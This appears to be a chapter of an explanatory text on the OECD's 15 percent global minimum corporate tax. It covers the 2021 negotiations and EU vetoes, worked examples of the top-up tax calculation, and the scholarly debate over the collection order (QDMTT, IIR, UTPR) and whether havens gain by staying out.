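Ireland, whose corporate tax rate was 12.5 percent, feared that a minimum of "at least 15%" would allow later increases, and the final text sets the minimum at exactly 15 percent. Ireland also kept its 12.5 percent rate for more than 160,000 businesses in groups with revenue below €750 million, according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland joins OECD International Tax agreement*. The European Commission promised that its directive would not go beyond the international deal, according to the Law Society of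 Ireland's *Government signs up to 15% corporate tax rate* (2021). A minister told the Oireachtas (2021), the Irish parliament, that the government expected to lose up to €2 billion in revenue in the medium term.

Estonia taxes profits at 20 percent, but only when a company distributes them to its shareholders. A subsidiary that reinvests all its profits pays no tax on them that year, so a foreign government might have treated it as untaxed. Estonia obtained a grace period under which no other country may add tax if the subsidiary distributes its profits within four years and pays the normal rate. Prime Minister Kaja Kallas said Estonia joined because taxation of large multinationals would change whatever it decided, according to ERR News' *Estonia joins global corporate tax reform*.

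*Hungary to join global minimum tax deal* (Zsoldos, 2021) explains that Hungary kept its 9 percent rate and the right to collect the difference between that rate and the global minimum from large groups itself. Hungary also gained from a more generous exclusion for real activity. Each group may exclude from the minimum tax profit equal to 5 percent of its payroll and tangible assets in a country, but the percentages are higher for the first ten years, starting at 10 percent of payroll and 8 percent of assets. For a subsidiary with a €100 million factory and a €50 million payroll, the excluded profit starts at €13 million and falls to €7.5 million.

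With these changes, 136 members joined the OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) on 8 October. The signatories included Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands (OECD, 2021). Signing obliged them to accept that others would apply the minimum tax, but not to introduce it themselves.

### Pillar One and the four countries that refused

Pillar One applied to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent. The countries where these groups had customers would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. If a company had €50 billion of revenue and €15 billion of profit, the first €5 billion of profit would stay under the old rules. A quarter of the other €10 billion, or €2.5 billion, would be divided among those countries in proportion to sales. A country with 6 percent of the sales could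 tax €150 million and would collect €37.5 million at a rate of 25 percent.

In return, countries had to abolish their digital services taxes. If all the company's €3 billion of sales in that country were digital services, a 3 percent tax would raise €90 million, more than twice as much as Pillar One would. Pillar One also covered profitable companies in other industries, so a country could still gain overall, depending on which companies sold there.

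Nigeria expected to lose from the agreement. The finance minister explained in *Statement by Mrs. (Dr.) Zainab Shamsuna Ahmed* (Ahmed, 2021) that only about 100 companies would be covered and that fewer than half of them mattered to Nigeria. The country would have had to give up its existing tax on many other companies that do business there remotely. It would also have had to accept binding settlement of disputes, although its constitution reserves tax cases for a federal court. Its chief negotiator called the minimum tax "not a deal breaker", according to *Nigeria is not in Hurry to Sign OECD Corporate Tax Agreement* (Oluwatobi, 2021), but countries had to accept both pillars or neither.

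Kenya had similar objections. It had recently introduced a digital services tax, and Reuters' *Kenya spurns global tax deal saying numbers need interrogation* quotes a tax official asking what the country would get for giving up what it already had. Pakistan also had digital taxes to lose, and its finance minister complained that the deal offered developing countries nothing. The OECD disagreed, estimating that Pakistan could gain up to $150 million a year from the minimum tax. Sri Lanka's reasons are less well documented. Chowdhary (2022), in *South Asia and the Need for Increased Tax Revenues*, says it refused because it would have lost revenue and freedom of action.

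Many poorer countries signed despite similar complaints. The political scientist Martin Hearson argues in Good Authority that lower-income countries usually enter tax negotiations after the powerful ones have settled the main points. The G7 deal of June 2021 fits that pattern.

### Why only the minimum tax went ahead

Pillar One needed a multilateral treaty to override the physical presence rule and to settle which countries would stop taxing the profit that market countries would gain the right to tax. Governments planned to sign the treaty in 2022 and apply it in 2023, but the OECD did not publish a full text until October 2023. Under that text, the treaty could not take effect unless the United States ratified it, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments then missed a June 2024 deadline for signing. According to Regfollower, India also held out over international arbitration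 and the treatment of its withholding taxes.

The minimum tax did not need such a treaty, because a country can use its own law to tax a resident parent company on its subsidiaries' profits, as the United States had done with Subpart F since the 1960s. The OECD published model rules in December 2021, and each parliament could pass its own version without waiting for the others.

So the minimum tax went ahead without Pillar One. Countries had promised to repeal their digital taxes only once Pillar One was in force, and most kept those taxes. Other countries have since added new ones, partly because the talks took so long, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Tax Deal Delays Spur Countries’ Embrace of Digital Taxes* (2025).

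### The vetoes in the European Union

The European Commission proposed a directive on the minimum tax in December 2021. By April 2022 only Poland still opposed it. The Polish government wanted a legally binding link to Pillar One, so that the minimum tax could not take effect without it. It was also waiting for pandemic recovery money that the EU had held back in a dispute over the independence of Polish courts. Poland lifted its veto in June, at the meeting where the other governments approved its recovery plan.

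Hungary announced a veto of its own at that meeting, although it had signed the OECD deal and backed the directive until then. It cited the war in Ukraine and rising inflation. In September France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands said they would introduce the tax even without unanimity. In December Hungary dropped its veto as part of a wider bargain, in which the EU approved Hungary's €5.8 billion recovery plan and reduced the amount of other funding it was freezing from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. Member states then adopted the directive, which required them to apply the tax from the end of 2023.

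The timing suggests that both governments used their vetoes at least partly to obtain money unrelated to corporate tax. Neither veto changed the 15 percent rate. As a concession, the directive let countries with no more than twelve affected parent companies postpone the main rules for six years, which Estonia chose to do.

### Explanations of the deal

*The Hypocritical Hegemon* (Hakelberg, 2020) argues that American politics decides international tax rules, and attributes this to divisions within the EU. The talks support the first claim, since they stalled after the United States withdrew and recovered once Biden took office. But the United States could not get its preferred rate, and the EU adopted its directive even though Congress had not brought GILTI into line with the agreement. American support seems to have been necessary for the political deal in 2021, but not for other countries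 to carry it out.

Other political scientists give more weight to the threat of digital services taxes. That threat helps explain why an administration suspicious of international agreements negotiated at all, but not why the American position hardened in 2020, when such taxes were spreading. Young therefore combines the two explanations. Digital taxes and GILTI made failing to agree worse for both sides, and Biden's domestic plans gave the United States a reason to compromise on Pillar One.

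Neither account fully explains why low-tax countries signed, but the design of the tax helps to. Mason observes that only a few key countries have to adopt the tax for it to apply widely, because a company's home country can collect what others leave untaxed. Hodge had predicted that the agreement would fail because members would cheat, as they do in oil cartels. But an oil producer that exceeds its quota keeps the extra revenue, whereas a haven that undercuts the minimum may leave the tax to another country. Kallas's reason for joining fits this explanation well. The design can't explain the timing, though, because the OECD had already recommended in 1998 and 2015 that countries tax parent companies on their subsidiaries' profits.

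South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues in its brief *OECD Two Pillar Solution Designed to Prevent the Offshoring of High Tech* (2026) that the minimum tax was meant from the start to bring production back to rich countries. The exclusion for payroll and factories is evidence against this, because it lets countries keep low taxes on part of the profit from real production. The complaint about unequal influence is better founded. Ireland, Estonia and Hungary could each block an EU directive, and the negotiators changed the text for them. Nigeria and Kenya could not stop anyone from applying the minimum tax, and their main objections went unanswered.

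## How the top-up tax is calculated

For each jurisdiction where it operates, a group covered by the minimum tax divides its tax by its profit to get its effective tax rate. If the rate is below 15 percent, the group owes the difference on most of its profit there. The details are in the OECD's model rules, *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021).

### Which groups and which profits

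The rules apply to groups that operate in more than one jurisdiction and had revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years. Pension funds, non-profit organisations and government bodies are exempt. A group can ignore a jurisdiction where its revenue averages less than €10 million a year and its profit less than €1 million. The €750 million threshold does not rise with inflation, so more groups cross it over time. *OECD Pillar Two Compliance Costs* (Bray, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a group with about €625 million of revenue in 2021 could have come under the rules by 2025 through price increases alone. It counts 2,195 covered groups with headquarters in the EU.

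The group takes each subsidiary's profit from the accounts that the subsidiary prepares for its parent's financial statements. Tax returns would be a poor starting point, because each state defines taxable profit for itself and a haven could exclude most profit from its definition. The group then adjusts the profit figure. For example, it leaves out income from international shipping, and it leaves out most dividends from its own subsidiaries because they would count the same profit twice.

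A group's published accounts omit payments between its own companies because these cancel out. The top-up calculation includes them. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2025) gives an example of a subsidiary that deals only with its sister companies. It adds nothing to the profit in the group's published accounts, but has a profit of 35,000 for the minimum tax. The same applies to a haven subsidiary whose income comes from royalties paid by its sister companies.

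### Which taxes count

The group adds up the taxes on income and profit that its companies in the jurisdiction owe for the year, including taxes that replace an ordinary corporate tax. It leaves out payroll taxes, sales taxes, and any tax it doesn't expect to pay within three years.

Companies often pay tax later than they record the profit, and without a correction this would make their tax rate look too low. Suppose a company earns €20 million before the cost of a new €10 million machine that will last ten years. Its accounts spread the cost over the ten years and show a profit of €19 million this year. Tax law lets it deduct the whole €10 million at once, so at a rate of 15 percent it pays €1.5 million, less than 8 percent of its accounting profit. Over the next nine years it has no machine cost left to deduct and pays an extra €1.35 million in total. The calculation counts this deferred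 tax in the first year, which brings the effective rate to 15 percent.

If the law instead let the company deduct €15 million for the same machine, it would never have to pay the tax it saved on the extra €5 million. That saving would lower its effective rate and could lead to a top-up tax.

### One rate for each jurisdiction

The effective tax rate is the total of these taxes in a jurisdiction divided by the total profit there. High taxes in Germany therefore cannot make up for untaxed profit in a haven, whereas under the American GILTI they can.

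A group can still average its tax rates within a jurisdiction. If one of its companies earns €100 million and pays 25 percent, and another in the same country earns €100 million and pays 5 percent, the group's effective rate there is 15 percent and it owes no top-up tax. A country with a normal corporate tax can therefore keep a special low rate for some income, as long as the groups that use it have enough highly taxed profit in the same country.

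### The formula

Before applying the top-up rate, the group deducts a fixed percentage of its payroll and tangible assets in the jurisdiction, 5 percent in the long run. What remains is its excess profit. Payroll includes pension contributions, health insurance and social security payments as well as wages. Tangible assets include buildings, machines and natural resources, but patents and trademarks do not count. The calculation is:

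effective tax rate = taxes ÷ profit

excess profit = profit − 5% × (payroll + tangible assets)

top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × excess profit

Suppose a group books €200 million of profit in a haven and pays €4 million in tax there. In the haven, it has a payroll of €20 million and tangible assets worth €30 million.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate | €4 million ÷ €200 million | 2% |
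| Deduction | 5% × (€20 million + €30 million) | €2.5 million |
| Excess profit | €200 million − €2.5 million | €197.5 million |
| Top-up rate | 15% − 2% | 13% |
| Top-up tax | 13% × €197.5 million | €25.675 million |

Including the €4 million it has already paid, the group's total tax is €29.675 million, or 14.8 percent of its profit. The top-up tax is the same whichever state collects it, and the haven gets the first chance to collect it.

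The calculation makes disputes over internal prices less important. In the earlier trademark example, an inspector had to prove that an €80 million royalty was too high. If the group is large enough to be covered and the haven subsidiary has no staff or assets, the group now owes €12 million in top-up tax on the royalty even if the inspector never challenges it. Shifting the profit still saves the group €8 million compared with paying 25 percent at home, down from €20 million without the top-up tax.

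### How a factory changes the result

Now suppose the group earns the same €200 million and pays the same €4 million in tax, but has a large factory in the haven, with a payroll of €300 million and tangible assets worth €900 million. Its deduction is 5 percent of €1,200 million, or €60 million. Its excess profit is €140 million, and its top-up tax is €18.2 million. The group's total tax is €22.2 million, or 11.1 percent of its profit.

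At this effective rate, each additional €100 million of payroll or assets lowers the top-up tax by €650,000 a year. That is too little to justify hiring staff a group doesn't need, but it can matter when the group is deciding where to put a factory it needs anyway. The benefit shrinks as the factory ages, because the deduction uses the asset's value after depreciation, averaged over the year. In an OECD example, a machine starts the year at €1.2 million and ends it at €1.12 million, so it counts as €1.16 million. Two years later it counts as €1 million.

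A factory with modest profits may owe no top-up tax. If the factory in the example earned €60 million instead of €200 million, the deduction would cover its entire profit, and the haven could leave it untaxed without another state collecting a top-up.

The deduction is larger in the first ten years. The following table shows the percentages in the OECD's model rules for selected years and the resulting top-up tax in the two examples.

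| Year | Share of payroll | Share of assets | Top-up tax, small office | Top-up tax, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.8% | 7.8% | €25.4 million | €13.1 million |
| 2026 | 9.4% | 7.4% | €25.5 million | €13.7 million |
| 2028 | 9.0% | 7.0% | €25.5 million | €14.3 million |
| 2030 | 7.4% | 6.2% | €25.6 million | €15.9 million |
| 2032 | 5.8% | 5.4% | €25.6 million | €17.4 million |
| From 2033 | 5.0% | 5.0% | €25.7 million | €18.2 million |

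The larger deduction makes almost no difference to the group with the small office, but in 2026 it saves the group with the factory about €4.5 million.

### What the minimum really is

People usually describe the agreement as a 15 percent minimum tax on profit. Devereux and Vella (2023), in *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition*, show that the floor is actually 15 percent of excess profit. Rearranging the formula makes this visible:

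total tax = 15% × excess profit + effective tax rate × deducted profit

The second part disappears if the haven charges no corporate tax. The group with the factory would then pay 15 percent of €140 million, or €21 million, which is 10.5 percent of its profit. The group with the small office would pay €29.625 million, or 14.8 percent. So the minimum rate is close to 15 percent when a group has little activity in the haven and can be much lower when it has a large factory there.

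The formula also gives a haven a reason to abolish its corporate tax for these groups and rely on the top-up tax. If the haven in the factory example abolished its 2 percent tax, the group would save €1.2 million, because the top-up tax does not apply to the deducted €60 million.

According to Devereux and Vella, the deduction was a compromise. Governments that wanted the minimum tax to deal only with profit shifting supported a generous deduction, so that states could still compete for real investment. Others wanted to limit that competition too, and would accept only a small deduction or none. The minimum tax goes further than the OECD's earlier projects, which accepted low taxes on real activity. It also applies to the most profitable factories, but countries can still compete over where they are built.

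### Refundable credits

A state can give a company €5 million by cutting the company's tax bill or by granting a refundable credit, which the state pays in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. The company gains the same amount either way, but the two count very differently in the top-up calculation.

Suppose the company earns €100 million, owes 15 percent tax and has no payroll or assets to deduct.

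| | No support | €5 million tax cut | €5 million refundable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the calculation | €100 million | €100 million | €105 million |
| Tax in the calculation | €15 million | €10 million | €15 million |
| Effective tax rate | 15% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Top-up tax | None | €5 million | €0.75 million |
| What the company keeps | – | Nothing | €4.25 million |

The tax cut lowers the tax counted in the calculation by its full value, so the top-up tax cancels the whole cut. The refundable credit is instead counted as additional income, so the company in effect pays only 15 percent tax on it. After the credit and the top-up tax, the company pays €10.75 million on the €100 million it earned from its business, well below the 15 percent minimum.

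The rules treat a refundable credit as income because a company can receive it even in a year when it owes no tax. This makes it resemble a cash grant, which companies record as income. A refundable credit qualifies for this treatment only if the state has to pay it within a set period. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) notes that credits which companies can sell to one another on the market receive similar treatment. A credit that can only reduce a tax bill counts as a tax cut.

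The distinction weakens the minimum tax, though it is easy to defend in accounting terms. Devereux and Vella point out that states can use grants and refundable credits to bring a group's tax below 15 percent of its excess profit. A haven could collect a top-up tax and return some of the money to the group this way.

### Incentives for real activity

In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework made some other tax incentives almost as safe as refundable credits, and in some cases safer. The change is part of the package that also exempted American groups from parts of the minimum tax. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets it out as a safe harbour, an optional rule that a group can use in place of part of the normal calculation. For financial years from 2026, a group may count certain tax incentives as taxes it has paid.

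For example, a research centre might make a profit of €100 million, have a payroll of €200 million and owe €15 million in tax. The state grants it a non-refundable credit worth 5 percent of its payroll, or €10 million, so it pays €5 million. Its excess profit is €90 million if we ignore its buildings. Under the normal calculation, its effective rate is 5 percent and its top-up tax is €9 million. Under the safe harbour, the €10 million credit counts as tax paid, which raises the effective rate to 15 percent, so the group owes no top-up tax even though the centre has paid only 5 percent of its profit in tax.

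A refundable credit of €10 million adds to profit, so it would have left the group with a top-up tax of about €1.4 million. Göbel and Behrens, tax advisers at Grant Thornton, describe the advantage of qualifying incentives over refundable credits as particularly controversial in *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*. To even out the treatment, the new rules also let groups count some refundable credits as qualifying incentives.

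In an OECD example, a group owes 1,500 in tax and receives credits worth 1,500, so on balance it pays nothing. Its profit is 11,000, including 1,000 of refundable credits. The safe harbour raises its effective rate from 9.1 percent under the normal calculation to 14.4 percent. This reduces its top-up tax from 650 to 60, before any deduction for payroll and assets.

The incentive has to depend on what the company spends or on the quantity of physical goods it produces in the jurisdiction. A credit per tonne of steel can qualify, but not one based on the value of the steel sold. A low tax rate on all patent income does not qualify because its value depends on profit. Governments must offer the incentive to companies generally, which rules out individually negotiated deals and incentives reserved for groups above the €750 million threshold.

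A cap limits how much a group can count. It is normally based on payroll or the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever gives the higher figure. The payroll cap is 5.5 percent of payroll, which is €11 million for the research centre. A group can instead choose a cap of 1 percent of the value of its tangible assets, but it must keep that choice for five years.

Because of the cap, the safe harbour barely reduces the top-up tax on shifted profit. In the haven example with the small office, 5.5 percent of payroll is €1.1 million. If the group's buildings and equipment there lose €1 million in value a year, it could count at most €1.1 million, compared with a top-up tax of €25.675 million. A government could still design an incentive that meets all the conditions but mainly gives large groups their top-up tax back. The Inclusive Framework plans to monitor for such incentives and disqualify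 them, but it was still working out how when it published the package.

### Compliance costs and simpler calculations

A group has to collect most of these figures for every jurisdiction where it operates, including those where it obviously pays more than 15 percent. Bray and colleagues surveyed finance and tax managers and estimated that EU groups would together spend €1.2 billion setting up the necessary systems and €517 million a year after that, with upper estimates of €2 billion and €865 million. The central estimates equal about €550,000 per group for setup and €235,000 a year after that. An earlier survey of German groups, in 2022, found setup costs of about €703,000 and annual costs of about €214,000 per group.

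Business associations distributed the EU questionnaire to their members, and companies with high costs may have been more likely to answer. Two of the study's four authors also work for the Tax Foundation, which has long criticised the minimum tax. But Benjamin Angel, the European Commission's director for direct taxation, gave a similar figure of €255,000 a year per company, or 0.004 percent of turnover, according to *EU Minimum Tax Compliance Burden Less Than US, EU Official Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025). The disagreement is mostly about whether a cost of that size matters.

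For a group that owes €25.675 million in a single haven, compliance costs are small compared with the tax. Bray and colleagues cite research on German groups that owe top-up tax, which found that the expected revenue far exceeded the compliance costs. But they object that the costs arise mainly in the countries where groups have their headquarters, while much of the revenue may go to low-tax countries. In a policy brief on the study, the German research institute ZEW (2025) concedes that the costs may look small beside the revenues of large multinationals, but argues that a company's ability to pay does not justify a complicated tax. Businesses in Deloitte's *2026 Global Tax Policy Survey* (2026) named additional compliance and reporting as the most significant effect of recent tax changes.

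The January 2026 package introduced a shorter test. A group takes its profit and tax in a jurisdiction from the figures its subsidiaries already send to the parent, then makes a limited number of adjustments. If the resulting tax rate is at least 15 percent, the top-up tax is zero and the group can skip the full calculation. The test is permanent. It becomes available everywhere for financial years starting in 2027, and a year earlier in jurisdictions that choose to allow it.

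Until now many groups have relied on a temporary test that uses their country-by-country reports. EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that the package extended this test by a year, through 2027. To pass it on the basis of its tax rate, a group needs a rate of at least 17 percent in 2026 and 2027. A group that does not use the temporary test for a jurisdiction in one year cannot use it there later, whereas groups can return to the permanent test under certain conditions. The cost estimates all predate the permanent test, so they may overstate what groups will pay once it is in general use.

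## Who collects the top-up tax and why staying out gains a haven little

The group with the small office in a haven owes €25.675 million in top-up tax, in addition to the €4 million it already pays there. Under the OECD's model rules, the haven has the first right to collect this money and the parent company's state has the second. Other states where the group operates share whatever is left.

### The order of collection

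The haven collects through a domestic top-up tax, whose official name is the qualified domestic minimum top-up tax (QDMTT). It applies only to groups covered by the minimum tax, so the haven can go on taxing all other companies at 2 percent. Other states must subtract it from the top-up tax they calculate themselves. Noked (2022), in *The Case for Domestic Minimum Taxes on Multinationals*, gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

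top-up tax left for other states = top-up rate × excess profit − domestic top-up tax

If the haven collects the full €25.675 million, nothing is left for other states, but if it collects only €20 million, they can collect the remaining €5.675 million.

Negotiators added the domestic top-up tax late. Their 2020 plan gave the parent company's state the first claim to top-up tax. The Tax Justice Network, Oxfam and other campaign groups objected that this favoured rich countries, where most multinationals have their headquarters. The plan mentioned domestic minimum taxes but left it unclear whether other states would have to credit them. The model rules of December 2021 gave the first claim to the state where the group books the profit.

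If the haven does not collect the top-up tax, the income inclusion rule (IIR) lets the parent company's state charge the parent, much as Subpart F has long done in the United States. The parent pays in proportion to its stake in the haven subsidiary. If outside investors own 20 percent of that subsidiary, the parent's state collects 80 percent of the €25.675 million, or €20.54 million. If the parent's state has no IIR but the group owns the haven subsidiary through a holding company in Luxembourg, Luxembourg can apply its own IIR to the holding company.

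The undertaxed profits rule (UTPR) comes last. It divides the uncollected tax among the states that have adopted the rule and where the group operates, giving equal weight to employees and tangible assets:

a state's share = ½ × its share of the employees + ½ × its share of the tangible assets

Suppose France and Spain are the only such states. France has 60 percent of the group's employees in the two countries and 40 percent of its tangible assets there. Its share is half, so each country collects €12.8375 million. If Spain had no UTPR, its employees and assets would not count, and France would collect the full €25.675 million.

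France collects its half from the group's French subsidiary, usually by refusing to let it deduct some of its costs. At a tax rate of 25 percent, France would have to disallow €51.35 million of deductions to raise €12.8375 million.

The UTPR also reaches low-taxed profit in the parent company's own state, which the IIR misses because it covers only foreign subsidiaries. If a group pays only 10 percent at home because of generous tax credits, other states can use the UTPR to collect the difference. Noked explains that an earlier plan would have capped this charge. The final rules have no cap, but they exempt groups that have only begun to expand abroad.

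### What each side gains

The table shows what happens to the €200 million of profit under each choice if the group owns the whole haven subsidiary and leaves the profit where it is. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Choice | Haven collects | Parent's state collects | Other states collect | Company pays | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state applies the minimum tax | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 196 |
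| The haven applies a domestic top-up tax | 29.675 | 0 | 0 | 29.675 | 170.325 |
| The haven abstains and the parent's state applies the IIR | 4 | 25.675 | 0 | 29.675 | 170.325 |
| The haven and the parent's state abstain, and other states apply the UTPR | 4 | 0 | 25.675 | 29.675 | 170.325 |

Once other states are ready to collect the top-up tax, a haven that doesn't collect it gives up €25.675 million a year. The company pays €29.675 million either way, because every state uses the same calculation, so it has no reason to reward the haven for staying out. It may even prefer the haven to collect. A British commentary, Tax Policy Associates' *So you dislike the OECD global minimum corporate tax?* (2023), points out that the UTPR leaves a group with complicated small bills in many countries, when it would rather pay once.

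A rival haven cannot offer much better terms. If the group moved the profit and the office to a haven with no corporate tax, its total bill would be €29.625 million, a saving of €50,000 a year. Before the minimum tax, the same move would have saved €4 million. This small gain from moving is the main difference from the bank information treaties of 2009, when havens that stayed outside took in deposits from havens that had signed.

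The haven's choice depends on what other states do. If no other state applied the minimum tax, a haven that introduced a 15 percent tax would risk losing the group to a rival.

### Which national laws count

A haven might collect €25.675 million from the group and quietly pay €20 million of it back. Other states therefore need not credit a domestic top-up tax unless it qualifies. To qualify, according to Noked, the law must calculate excess profit as the model rules do and raise the tax on it to 15 percent. The haven must also administer the tax in line with those rules and may not provide any benefits related to it. A refund reserved for groups that pay the top-up tax would break the last condition, but a grant scheme open to all companies would not necessarily break it. The subsidies described in the previous section therefore remain possible.

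If the law does not qualify, the haven loses its first claim on the top-up tax, and other states can calculate a top-up tax of their own. The IIR and the UTPR must also qualify, because otherwise a state could claim a share of the tax without applying the agreed calculation.

The Inclusive Framework decides which laws qualify through peer review. Because full reviews take time, it introduced a fast-track process in 2024, according to Regfollower. A jurisdiction certifies its own law and can receive qualified status for a transitional period. The OECD has published the results in a central record since January 2025. PwC's *OECD attempts to address global minimum tax compliance concerns* reports that the record contained 44 income inclusion rules and 50 domestic top-up taxes by May 2026. The Bahamas, which has no general corporate income tax, was among the latest additions.

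The record also identifies domestic taxes that other states accept without a second calculation. Noked proposed such a shortcut in early 2022 because groups would otherwise have to calculate a top-up tax for the parent's state, then subtract the haven's tax and arrive at zero. The transitional process relies on each government's description of its own law, so a hidden refund might not be discovered until the full review.

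### What a haven can still lose

A haven that collects the top-up tax may still end up worse off than before the agreement. Booking €200 million of profit in the haven used to save the group €46 million a year compared with a 25 percent tax at home. It now saves about €20 million. Some groups will decide that the smaller saving isn't worth the trouble and will bring their profit home.

With the higher tax, the haven in the example would still collect its original €4 million if only about €29 million of the €200 million in profit stayed. But a haven can also lose all of the shifted profit. *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (Chen, 2024) models two countries and shows that even a minimum just above the small country's own rate can reduce its revenue. This can happen when the two countries are of similar size and profit shifting is moderately costly.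 Both countries then set their rates below the minimum to attract investment, which removes the reason to shift profit between them.

Noked expects financial centres with real business, such as Hong Kong and Singapore, to gain from a domestic top-up tax, but doubts that havens with little activity will. Other states can still use the arm's length principle to challenge the profits booked in those havens, or tax them under rules like Subpart F. If the group pays the haven €29.675 million and then loses such a dispute at home, booking profit in the haven becomes expensive.

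These losses give havens a reason to regret the agreement but only a weak reason to stay out of it, because other states' minimum taxes make a haven less attractive whether or not it collects the top-up tax itself.

### Mason's argument that states have no exit

The legal scholar Ruth Mason calls rules of this kind "fiscal fail-safes", meaning that when one state does not tax a profit, another automatically does. *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery* (Mason 2022) traces the design to the BEPS measures against financial instruments that two countries classify differently. Suppose a company pays its sister company in another country €10 million on such an instrument. The payer's country treats the payment as interest and lets the payer deduct it, while the recipient's country treats it as a dividend and does not tax it. Under BEPS, the payer's country should refuse the deduction. If it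 does not, the recipient's country should tax the €10 million. Either country can end the arrangement alone, so a country that profits from it cannot keep it going by itself.

Without a UTPR, a group could avoid the IIR by moving its parent company to a state that hasn't adopted one, and states that had adopted the rule would come under pressure to repeal it to keep their headquarters. With a UTPR, the group gains nothing by moving, because states where it has employees and assets collect the tax that the new parent state doesn't. Mason concludes that no state can protect a multinational from the minimum tax, so each does best to adopt the rules and collect as early in the order as it can.

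Switzerland fits this account. It had long used low taxes to attract companies, but its government proposed a constitutional amendment to introduce the minimum tax, and voters approved it in 2023. Swiss politicians could support the tax without wanting multinationals to pay more, as long as they believed other countries would otherwise collect the money.

Mason acknowledged that, to get started, the system needs enough states to adopt the rules that multinationals can't arrange their business to avoid them, and she said nobody knew how many states that would take, or which. But most of the largest multinationals have their parent companies in a handful of high-tax countries, and companies from the large economies invest heavily in one another's markets. She therefore thought the minimum tax could survive without some important parent states, including the United States.

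Mason's article appeared in September 2022, while Hungary was blocking the EU directive. She argued that by choosing a directive, the EU had again let its members escape the minimum tax by refusing it, which the tax was designed to prevent. If France, Germany and other large members had passed national laws, a Hungarian refusal would only have cost Hungary revenue. Under the directive, Hungary could stop the tax in all 27 countries. She suggested separate national laws instead, or enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine members go ahead without the others.

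The directive did have advantages. It could bring in 27 countries at once, which would put more pressure on the United States, and it offered some protection against claims that the new tax breached existing tax treaties. The unanimity rule, which had let Hungary block the directive, has made it hard to undo since Hungary dropped its veto. A member that regrets the tax cannot repeal it alone, because changing the directive would again require every member's consent.

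### Cui's argument about home states

The haven's decision is easy only if other states will collect the top-up tax. Wei Cui, a tax scholar at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the countries where multinationals are headquartered have good reason to collect it. Cui's *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (2024) assumes that governments try to maximise national income, which includes the profits of their countries' companies as well as tax revenue.

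The table's figures can illustrate the argument if we assume that all the group's shareholders live in the parent's state. Before the minimum tax, the company keeps €196 million. If the parent's state applies the IIR, the company keeps €170.325 million and the government gets €25.675 million, so the country as a whole still has €196 million. But the haven then introduces a domestic top-up tax and collects the €25.675 million first. The IIR now raises nothing, and the parent's country is left with €170.325 million, so applying the IIR has cost it €25.675 million.

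Cui cites estimates for Germany by the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier. If havens did not react, an IIR would raise between €5.1 billion and €6.7 billion a year from profits that German groups hold in low-tax countries. If the havens collected the tax first, they would get that money, and Germany would gain only €1.7 billion to €1.9 billion, from German groups shifting less profit abroad. Cui counts even this gain as only a transfer from German companies to the German government, and the payments to havens as a loss to the country.

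Cui therefore expects the system to unravel. Once havens collect the top-up tax, a parent state can repeal its IIR without losing revenue. Its companies then look for havens without a domestic top-up tax, and the remaining havens drop theirs to keep the business. A haven could speed this up by charging the tax only to groups whose parent states apply an IIR, which Cui says the model rules did not prohibit. In the published version of the article, Cui (2024) calls the minimum tax "incentive incompatible".

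The transfer to havens is real, but the calculation probably overstates the loss to a country such as Germany. Many large companies have foreign shareholders, who bear part of the loss. If foreigners owned half the group in the example, its home country would lose about €12.8 million instead of €25.675 million. The German figures also cover only German groups. When American or French groups stop shifting profit out of Germany, the extra tax they pay there adds to German national income.

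The unravelling also depends on whether other states apply the UTPR after a parent state repeals its IIR. If they do, the company still pays €29.675 million, and its home country is left with the same €170.325 million as when the haven collects. Cui argues from this that the UTPR gives a parent state no reason to adopt an IIR, since the country loses €25.675 million either way. But by the same reasoning, the parent state gains nothing by repealing one. Cui accepts that the UTPR gives a parent state a reason to top up low-taxed profit within its own borders, because otherwise foreign governments would collect that tax.

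### How strong a threat the last rule is

Mason and Cui therefore disagree mainly about the UTPR. Cui thinks it is weak because France can collect only from the group's French business, which it could always have taxed more heavily, and because the group can leave if France charges too much.

In a simplified version of Cui's example, a company invests only where it can earn at least 10 percent. A €100 million factory in the haven would earn €9 million, so the haven offers a tax break worth €1 million. France responds by charging the company's French business €1 million under the UTPR. If the French business earns barely 10 percent, the company invests in a third country instead, and France loses the business. If the French business earns 12 percent, the company keeps it and gives up the factory, because the French charge cancels the tax break. The haven would also lose the factory if it replaced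 the tax break with a domestic top-up tax, so it has nothing to gain from introducing one.

The haven benefits from collecting the tax only if both investments are profitable enough to go ahead anyway. Cui considers this unusual and asks why governments that could safely tax such profits had not already done so.

For shifted profit, however, the case is normal. The group has €200 million of profit that it can book almost anywhere, and it doesn't need a tax break to make a factory in the haven worthwhile. The haven kept its tax at 2 percent because a higher rate would have driven the profit to a rival. When moving saves only €50,000, the haven can raise its tax. So Cui's example is a good argument that the UTPR may not make poor countries give up tax breaks for factories, but it applies less to havens that depend on booked profit.

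Acting with other countries also gives France some protection. If France alone raised its tax on the group by €12.8375 million, the group might move its French operations to Spain. Under the UTPR, Spain would collect the whole €25.675 million after such a move, so the group would save no top-up tax by leaving France.

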